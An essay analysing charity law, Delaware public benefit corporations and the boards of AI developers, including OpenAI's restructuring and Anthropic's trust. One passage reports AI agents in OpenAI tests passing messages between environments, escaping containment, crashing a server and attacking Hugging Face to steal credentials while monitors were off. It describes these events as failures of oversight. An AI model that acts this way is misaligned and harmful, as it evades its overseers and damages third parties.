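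People disagree deeply about some of these causes, above all religion. Judges generally treat religions alike and don't ask which is true, but they do expect some evidence of a benefit to outsiders. *Gilmour v Coats* (1949) concerned a gift to a convent of Carmelite nuns, who never left it and believed that their prayers helped the whole world. The House of Lords held that no court could establish whether the prayers worked, so the gift was not charitable. Nobody doubted that the nuns meant to benefit everyone, as broad a group as any AI company aims to serve.

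### Causes that people dispute

The National Anti-Vivisection Society wanted Parliament to ban all experiments on living animals. In 1895 Mr Justice Chitty held that societies like this were charities because they intended to benefit the community, and he thought a court need not decide whether the community would actually benefit. Half a century later, the Society claimed exemption from income tax on about £2,900 a year of investment income. The tax commissioners found that animal experiments had led to many valuable cures, and that the loss to medicine from a ban would far outweigh any improvement in public morals.

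The House of Lords agreed in 1947 that the Society was not a charity. The commentary *Notes of Cases* (1948) reports that Lord Simonds strongly disapproved of Chitty's view that good intentions were enough. Radan's *Antivivisection and Charity* identifies the Society's political aims as a further ground for the decision.

Weighing benefits against harms is a reasonable way to deal with a factual dispute, but this dispute was partly moral. The commissioners had plenty of evidence about medicine but no express evidence about morals. Someone who thinks it wrong to cut up a living dog, whatever doctors learn from it, would say the judges decided the moral question by leaving it out. Lord Simonds accepted that ideas of public benefit change over time, and that this makes the law somewhat uncertain.

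English judges have been even more reluctant to assess the merits of changing the law. In 1917 Lord Parker said a trust for political objects was invalid because a court has no means of judging whether a proposed change in the law would benefit the public. Amnesty International later set up a trust to seek the release of prisoners of conscience and the abolition of torture. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), Mr Justice Slade held that the trust was not charitable because its main aims required governments to change their laws or policies. He thought judges who ruled on such changes would be doing the legislature's job, and that they knew too little about the likely effects in foreign countries.

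Amnesty had recently won the Nobel Peace Prize, and few people in Britain can have supported torture. So the rule in *McGovern* depends on who should decide, not on whether people disagree about the cause.

Australia's judges share the concern about who should decide but draw the opposite conclusion. Aid/Watch, a small campaigning group, argued that Australia could spend its foreign aid better, and in 2006 the tax authorities withdrew its charitable status. In the High Court of Australia's *Aid/Watch Incorporated v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010), five of the seven judges restored it. They found that Lord Parker's rule had little earlier authority behind it. The only earlier case he cited was about a trust to print a treatise on the supremacy of the Pope, and in 1898 an English judge had upheld a trust for a village hall devoted to "Conservative principles".

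The majority pointed out that the Australian Constitution relies on citizens to agitate for political change. Lawful public debate about relieving poverty is therefore good for the public in itself, and a court can recognise this without deciding whether Aid/Watch is right about foreign aid.

This approach suits a divided society better than Slade's. People who think Aid/Watch is wrong can start their own charity, and judges don't have to choose between them. But it only covers organisations that contribute to public debate. Suppose somebody challenged the status of a charity set up to build AGI for everyone's benefit, in a country that followed the English cases. The charity couldn't rely on public debate as its public benefit, because its work would be building something. The judges would have to weigh the promised cures against the danger, as the English courts did with vivisection, but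 with much less evidence.

A group that campaigned for a ban on AGI would probably count as political in England. It would have a better chance of charitable status in Australia, though the High Court there left open how far its reasoning extends beyond the traditional charitable subjects.

### The Attorney General as the public's representative

An attorney general can demand a charity's accounts, ask a court to remove its trustees, and oppose a change of purpose. England also has a Charity Commission. Few American attorneys general have many staff for this work. Lott and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 full-time staff across the United States, which has more than a million charities.

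This system works best when the purpose is clear and the trustees want to depart from it. When Beryl Buck died in 1975, she left shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other good causes in Marin County, near San Francisco. An oil company then bought the firm she had invested in, and her gift grew to several hundred million dollars. Marin was already one of the richest counties in America. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some in poorer counties nearby. California's Attorney General opposed the request, and the judge refused it in 1986. This kept the money in Marin, as Buck had chosen, although it would very likely have done more good in Oakland.

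In other cases it is less clear whose interests an attorney general is serving. In 2002 the trustees of a school for needy children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, planned to sell the school's controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The townspeople feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's Attorney General, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated from the share price that his intervention cost the trust about $850 million.

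Many of the townspeople could vote in the election, unlike the children for whom Milton Hershey had founded the school. An attorney general can represent the public even if it has no common purpose, but he has to choose which part of it to listen to. When a charity claims to serve humanity, most of the people concerned will live outside his state.

### Whether directors can serve more than shareholders

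American company lawyers had a famous argument in the early 1930s about whom directors should serve. Adolf Berle, of Columbia, wrote in 1931 that directors should use all their powers for the benefit of the shareholders. Merrick Dodd, of Harvard, replied in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932) that the public had come to see a company as having "a social service as well as a profit-making function". He thought that managers should be free to consider employees, customers and the general public, and that some already did.

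Berle worried about what managers would do once they no longer answered to shareholders, though he had no particular affection for shareholders themselves. He warned against giving up the emphasis on profit until somebody could offer a "clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". In 1954 he conceded that events had settled the argument in Dodd's favour, at least for the time being, but this was a point about how companies behaved and left open how responsibilities to anyone else could be enforced.

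Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel put Berle's worry more bluntly in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), arguing that a manager who must serve both the shareholders and the community "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither". She can say that she closed a factory for the investors, or that profits fell because she was protecting jobs.

Easterbrook and Fischel's argument is a good one, but it misidentifies why their manager escapes accountability. The community can't sue her, and even if it could, a court would have no standard by which to judge her. A trustee who invests for a widow and her children also has several masters, but she is answerable to all of them because each can take her to court. Having more than one master makes the standard harder to write, but it doesn't rule one out.

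### Delaware's statute

The public benefit corporation, set out in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, is an attempt to write Dodd's view into law. Delaware amended its company law again in 2026, but only in three other sections, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

Section 362 requires the company to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as such. No judge or official has to agree beforehand that the purpose is beneficial, so the anti-vivisectionists and the people who supplied the laboratories could each have formed a PBC.

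Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company and the public benefit, but gives none of these priority or a minimum share. Section 365(b) rules out a duty to people who would gain from the public benefit or who are affected by the company's conduct. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

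Section 365(c) protects directors further. Two other rules allow a company to excuse its directors from paying damages and to cover their legal costs. For the purposes of those rules, a director's failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if she has no conflict of interest and the certificate does not provide otherwise. Such a director can therefore get the balance wrong at little risk to her own money.

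Under section 366, the board must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of people affected. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses its own success. It needn't publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the company's certificate or bylaws require this.

Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national stock exchange, at least 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

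| Value of the company | Shares needed if unlisted | Shares needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |

Shareholders of an unlisted company worth $1.5 trillion would need $30 billion of shares between them to bring a claim. Hardly anyone but founders, big funds and corporate partners could meet that threshold, and they are often the people who chose the board. Once the company lists, $2 million of shares is enough, or about one share in every 750,000. A foundation that worried about AI could then buy enough shares to challenge later decisions. A patient harmed by the company's model might have a claim in negligence, but she couldn't sue over how the board balances its duties without the shares.

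Shareholders can also abandon the purpose. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that until 2020 the statute required a supermajority to turn a PBC into an ordinary company. It no longer does, though a company can set a higher threshold in its certificate. Beryl Buck's trustees, by contrast, could not have voted to remove the commitment to Marin County from her will.

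### The first case about the balance

The statute produced almost no case law for thirteen years, and the first substantial ruling concerned a dispute about money. MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students at American universities. In January 2025 it was about to fall below the $17 million in cash that its own lenders required it to hold. One day before the deadline, two funds that already owned a quarter of its shares offered to rescue it in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares. The parties eventually set the conversion price at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 that investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the funds about 85 per cent of the company.

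The board appointed a committee of three independent directors, which hired advisers and looked for better offers. Holders of more than half the shares demanded a vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one, but the committee approved the deal without a vote. Other shareholders sued, and in July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*.

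Ordinary Delaware directors who sell control have a sole duty to seek the best price. Cook reasoned that this duty would conflict with a PBC's duty to balance three interests. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent, and the rescue was plainly not worthless, so the remaining question was whether the directors had informed themselves. Cook suggested that plaintiffs who want to show that directors failed to do so may have to address all three interests. These plaintiffs had complained only about the search for a better price. They argued too late, and without supporting facts, that the committee had done no balancing.

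The first lawsuit about a PBC's duties contained no real argument about whether the deal was good for students, which is unsurprising because only shareholders could sue and they had lost money. Cook left open whether a court should ever ask if a board balanced competing interests reasonably when selling control. If a later judge decides that it should, a better-prepared shareholder might get further, particularly one who asked to see the company's records before suing. Simmerman and colleagues expect significant protection for a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose.

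### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

Shareholders' own interests can also bring the public into company law. Most of Meta's public shareholders are large funds that also hold shares in many other companies. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that such investors lose if Meta raises its profits by damaging the rest of the economy, and that its directors therefore had to consider the economy as a whole. In his complaint, he contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion the company spent on buying back its own shares in 2021.

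In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed McRitchie's claim that directors owe duties to shareholders as diversified investors. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in the company those directors run, as American courts had assumed for two centuries. If McRitchie had won, the directors of every large Delaware company would have owed something close to a general-interest duty, with the interests of diversified investors serving as a proxy for the public's.

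Laster took the policy argument seriously, but relied on two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, to answer it. They doubt that people who can't agree as voters on how to solve a social problem will do any better as shareholders. They also point out that what suits a diversified investor may not suit the public. For example, someone who owns shares in every airline would gain if all the airlines raised their fares.

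The point about airlines is the more convincing of the two. A lack of consensus may be a reason not to impose a social goal on every company, but it doesn't prevent founders from choosing one for their own company and investors from knowingly buying shares in it. Laster accepted this and cited the PBC statute as an example. The ruling also allows an ordinary board to consider the wider economy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) raises the concern that the ruling's broad wording casts doubt on that freedom.

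Laster preferred regulation for harms such as pollution, but he also insisted that directors may not treat fines as a business cost. A director who knowingly lets the company break the law to make money is disloyal to the company, even if the profits far exceed the penalty. This duty gives directors a further reason to obey safety laws, but it does nothing where no law exists. Leo Strine, a former Chief Justice of Delaware, used to favour outside regulation for similar reasons. Since retiring, he has become more sympathetic to changing company law because he thinks companies have used their power to weaken regulators.

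### What directors do with their freedom

More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, suppliers and local communities when they decide whether to sell the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined how directors used this freedom in more than a hundred sales of public companies to private equity firms over two decades. Private equity firms often buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and have strong incentives to cut costs, which gave employees good reason to worry about these sales.

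The directors bargained well for shareholders, and often for themselves and the company's executives, but obtained very little for anyone else. Some agreements contained promises about pay or the location of the headquarters, but the researchers thought these were mostly cosmetic because employees and towns generally had no right to enforce them. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID*, a later study by the same three researchers, found much the same in large deals made during the pandemic, when executives often spoke about their responsibilities to society.

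A sale may be a poor test of how directors usually behave. Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) argue in *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals* that boards that pay attention to groups other than shareholders in ordinary times can forget them during a takeover. Some evidence also suggests that the statutes had an effect outside takeovers. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2016), in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation*, found that companies produced more patents, and more widely cited ones, after their states adopted constituency statutes. But states often passed these laws along with other defences against takeovers, so it is hard to tell which law made the difference.

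Constituency statutes permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, whereas the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute requires it. Changing "may" to "shall" might make directors do better, but probably not by much, because their incentives are the same. Shareholders elect them, only shareholders can sue over how they balance competing interests, and directors often own shares themselves.

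There is still little research on PBCs. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found in *The Future or Fancy?* that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in PBCs. This could mean investors value the public purpose, or that they don't expect it to cost them anything.

In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Fisch and Solomon examined the purpose clauses of the most economically important public benefit corporations and concluded that most of the clauses were too vague and aspirational to matter legally or to serve as a reliable check on the company. Some states require a similar kind of company to publish an annual report, but in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of these companies had complied.

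### Writing a rule into the certificate

When the directors of an AI company that is a public benefit corporation disagree about whether releasing a model would benefit humanity, Delaware law protects the directors who prevail, as long as they are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision. A judge can act against a director who took a bribe or never read the safety report without having to decide what benefits humanity. Because judges don't have to settle that question, the statute can work in a divided society, but it also does very little for the public. Berle would probably have said that it relaxes directors' duty to shareholders without making them responsible to anybody else.

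Founders can tie the board more tightly through the company's certificate. In *McRitchie*, Laster described how a certificate can limit what a company may do at all, and drafted a clause that would confine a company to businesses that don't profit at the expense of the wider economy. If directors went outside such a limit, a plaintiff could ask a court to declare their actions void. Delaware's code also allows the state's Attorney General to ask a court to stop a company from carrying on business that its certificate doesn't authorise, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on shareholders.

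Directors who disagree about what is good for humanity can still tell whether they have broken a limit of this kind, because it is a rule rather than a goal. An AI company could, for example, adopt a clause denying itself the power to release any model that fails a named test run by an outside body. The directors would have to obey the clause even if they all came to regret it, unless they proposed an amendment and the shareholders approved it.

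## What the boards of frontier AI developers owe

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance three sets of interests without giving any of them priority. Each company also has a second body meant to keep it to its purpose. For OpenAI this is the nonprofit that founded it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and for Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Directors and trustees owe different duties, and different people can enforce them. Alphabet, which owns Google, is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary company.

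| Who has the duty | What they must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Serve its charitable mission | The Attorneys General of California and Delaware |
| Directors of OpenAI's company, on safety and security | Consider the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | The Foundation, which can replace them, with the Attorneys General behind it |
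| The same directors, on everything else | Balance shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission | Shareholders with enough shares, including the Foundation |
| Anthropic's directors | Balance the same three interests | Shareholders with enough shares, and whoever elects each director |
| Anthropic's trustees | Use their votes so that the company balances its goals responsibly | The company and, under the 2023 terms, some long-standing shareholders |
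| Alphabet's directors | Serve the company and its shareholders | Shareholders |

Members of the public appear nowhere in the last column, though they can write to an attorney general or buy shares.

### OpenAI while the mission came first

In 2016 OpenAI asked the American tax authorities to recognise it as a charity. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance* quotes the application, in which OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had no plans then to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with companies, but it has since done both. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, found the application typical and saw nothing wrong with plans that developed later, provided OpenAI reported them, which it did.

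In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors. Under the operating agreement, the subsidiary's duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The agreement also capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit full control of management. Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the two Attorneys General that these terms made the mission enforceable, because the Attorneys General could supervise the nonprofit's board, which could direct everything the subsidiary did. On paper, this duty was stronger than the one either OpenAI's or Anthropic's company has now.

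In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying, without giving details, that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, the board had told the company's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

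The directors were right, at least in principle, that a nonprofit that exists to make AGI benefit everyone needn't keep its own subsidiary alive, just as a hospital trust may close a dangerous hospital. The board also had the legal power to remove Altman, but his removal would have achieved nothing if nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft and carried on the same work without a charity above them.

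*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses OpenAI's history to warn about "amoral drift", the tendency of companies with a social purpose to slide towards maximising profit. It argues that unusual corporate structures may not stop this, because investors and skilled employees have leverage that the structures don't remove. This fits what happened in 2023, though money may not explain all of it. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale, but some presumably thought that removing Altman would hurt the mission, and the board gave them little reason to change their minds. The law firm that the new board hired to review the dismissal concluded that the previous directors had lost trust in Altman, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety.

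### What the 2025 restructuring kept

When OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, Not For Private Gain objected that the new directors would have to balance the mission against profit, whoever had elected them. If the nonprofit fired directors for choosing profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. This probably exaggerates the difficulty, since the statute lets directors favour the mission and the nonprofit could look for people who would. The more serious worry was that directors could equally favour profit, and that the Attorneys General would have no direct way to stop them.

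The Attorneys General obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The Foundation alone appoints those directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. The Attorneys General must have 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that safety would come first. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first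 proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

The mission used to take priority in every decision and now does so in one class of decisions. On other matters, The Fletcher School points out, the company's board decides how to weigh the competing interests. Investors' profits are no longer capped, and the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's shares.

Directors who disagree about what benefits humanity can all follow the mission-only rule, because it only excludes one kind of reason. A director who wanted to release a risky model to raise the share price would break it. But OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the rule covers.

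Commercial pressure can also influence directors through arguments about the mission. According to the Charter, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society. A director could therefore sincerely argue that delaying a release would harm humanity by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The rule permits this argument, even though the argument favours the same release that a director thinking only of the share price would want. One protection is to set in advance the conditions that would make the company stop.

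OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability in, for example, hacking. But the framework left the safeguards for that level to be written later. Not For Private Gain found that they were still missing in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level in hacking. The company paused some of its work on Astra and promised new safeguards and an updated framework. That was better than carrying on, but it meant OpenAI was writing the rule while it had a valuable model waiting.

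Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's nonprofit had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Some critics have paid more attention to this change than to the mission-only rule, but the rule puts more legal pressure on directors than the word did. The change also matters less because the Charter's version of the mission never contained "safely", although the old operating agreement did refer to "safe" AGI.

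### The safety committee and the Hugging Face intrusion

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that other models had been delayed because it asked for more information. He said the company hadn't resisted.

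These delays are the best public evidence that the duty affects what OpenAI does. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Delaying a minor product for a week is much easier than delaying the model that the year's revenue depends on.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its own models. Not For Private Gain has assembled an account, largely from the company's disclosures. OpenAI was running tests in closed environments on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. As early as May, a team noticed agents from separate environments leaving one another messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server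 and resumed the tests three days later.

The agents got out again, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

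Delaware law has a standard for boards that miss warnings like these. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the risks most central to the business. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the company's directors to go ahead because the board appeared to have had no system for hearing about food safety.

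OpenAI would meet the most basic version of the standard because it has a committee. But nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. If the Foundation sees itself that way, the committee will probably hear about problems late, because it will depend on the people it oversees to report them.

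None of this proves that OpenAI's directors put money before the mission. Engineers can misjudge a warning without thinking about profit, and models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems, although in less serious incidents. Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, and the public evidence supports little more than that. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation. California's Attorney General is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement.

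The agreement required OpenAI to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Several also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

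A shared board has some advantages, since directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than outsiders would. But it weakens every remedy that depends on the Foundation. The Foundation holds about a quarter of the shares, well above the threshold for suing the company's directors over how they balance competing interests, but nine of those directors are also its own.

OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026 and apparently had not appeared by early December. That report would be an obvious place to explain what the committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

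### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued the company in 2024. He claimed that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In May 2026, after a trial in California, the court dismissed the case because Musk had sued too late, and he has appealed.

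The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding whether OpenAI's early promises obliged it to remain a nonprofit, or whether it broke them by building a business with charitable money. Neither OpenAI nor Musk can fairly cite the case as a finding on whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

Musk also has a competing AI company, so he would have gained from a ruling that weakened OpenAI, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Rivals are often the only ones with the money and the motive to bring a case like this, which is a good reason to have an attorney general who needs neither. The trial did produce sworn testimony from Kolter and Taylor, which is the source of much of what the public knows about the committee.

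### Anthropic's trustees and founders

California's attorney general supervises the OpenAI Foundation's mission, but no attorney general supervises Anthropic's, because Anthropic was never a charity. Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up in 2023. When it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, was joining the Trust, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. In Miller and Gold's terms, the trustees have a governance mandate.

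Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders vote together through their own company, which holds one special share. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, this share carries no right to profits but has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other directors.

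The Trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that, as a failsafe for investors, a supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but also pointed out this shareholder power.

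Since the flotation, that power seems to belong mainly to insiders. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if they act with employees, who have a class of shares for votes on special matters. An employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity. This cleverly gives more say to people who will not keep the money, but the trustees may be objecting to those employees' own work.

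A reasonable defence of founders' control is that the founders may care more about safety than a pension fund does, and their special share prevents investors from replacing them with people who would cut the safety budget. But the share also protects them from everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times. Special shares have let the family that controls the newspaper protect independent journalism, but they also let Zuckerberg run Meta as he sees fit.

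The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' shares disappear. The Trust would then have much more independence. But if AI develops as fast as Anthropic expects, the most important decisions will probably come while the founders are still in control.

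Anthropic is candid about some of this with investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The company also warns that it can't assure anyone that it will achieve its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) treats this warning with some sarcasm, which is a little unfair, because companies have to disclose such risks and a promise of success would be worse.

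Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic incident involving its AI could cause damage too large for the company to insure against. If Anthropic couldn't pay for that damage, it owes the public more care than a company that could pay for its mistakes. Disclosing the risk to investors in a prospectus doesn't mean anyone else has consented to it.

The flotation has made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance competing interests. At the opening price of $111.50, about 18,000 shares were enough to meet the $2 million threshold for such a suit. The Trust probably couldn't sue on the basis of its special share, which has no economic rights, so it has to work through the directors it elects and removes.

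### A developer without the duty

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, also says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet has no public benefit clause, nonprofit parent or trust to support that mission. Its directors may pursue the mission if they think it good for the company, and no one can sue them for neglecting it. They must still obey the law and, after *Marchand*, make a good-faith effort to monitor the most serious risks.

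Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the three companies and concludes that they all end up following the market, whatever their legal form. Building AI costs so much that they need investors, and she argues that they resolve conflicts between money and mission in favour of money. This is easy to believe when Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large can't easily stop selling its product.

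Yet similar behaviour doesn't prove that the structures make no difference, because they may matter only in rare decisions. OpenAI's committee delayed two models, and no equivalent body at Alphabet has a charitable duty to do so. Lévesque's conclusion is more convincing about everyday business than about emergencies, which the structures are mainly meant for. It is also hard to know what companies without the structures would have done in the same position.

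Google's record on weapons shows that a company can drop a commitment that nothing binds it to keep. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It could remove those commitments just by revising the published text, and it did so in February 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures would not necessarily have prevented the same change, because neither company's stated purpose mentions weapons.

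### Who decides what the military may do

Anthropic sought assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed that contract, and OpenAI hasn't said.

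American courts have disagreed about how the government treated Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that ruling still stood in mid-November, after Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

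The government has a serious argument that elected officials should determine the general interest. Americans elect their government and can vote it out, but they have no such power over Anthropic's directors. If every supplier could attach its own conditions to how the army fights, defence policy would depend partly on which companies had the best technology. On this view, a company that disagrees should argue its case in public like anyone else.

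But refusing to sell something is different from governing. Anthropic wasn't stopping the Pentagon from buying another model, and OpenAI's deal shows how quickly the Pentagon could do so. A company that must supply its product for any purpose the government chooses is much like Oakeshott's dissenter, drafted by the state into a project she doesn't share. The Pentagon was free to take its business elsewhere, but it needed a better reason to brand the company a security risk as well, and the appeals court thought it had one. The worry about influence has some basis, since a military that depends on a model has to know that its maker won't interfere with it in a crisis. But that worry applies to any supplier that can alter its models remotely, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

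Anthropic's conditions are also an odd fit with a duty to humanity. Nearly everyone has an interest in not living under arbitrary power, so it makes sense to set a condition against mass surveillance. Yet Anthropic's condition protected only Americans, about 4 per cent of the people the company says it wants to benefit. Anthropic may have chosen it because it seemed the most the government might accept, and because most states spy on foreigners. Those are sensible reasons for a supplier negotiating a contract, but a surveillance system is no less dangerous to someone in Karachi than to an American.

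People disagree more about autonomous weapons. A soldier defending her country against a larger army may want them, while a villager in the area they patrol may fear being mistaken for a target. Both have reason to object to uses for which the model is too unreliable, since neither wants a weapon that picks the wrong target. Once the weapons work well, a board that still refuses to allow them can't appeal to an interest that nobody disputes, so its refusal expresses its own judgement. That judgement may be right, but the company should present it as a decision about what it is willing to do, without claiming to speak for humanity.

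### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

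Meanwhile, a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Both groups of plaintiffs can say they are defending the public. The subscribers want better products sooner, which most customers would probably like, and the advocacy groups want to prevent those products from killing people.

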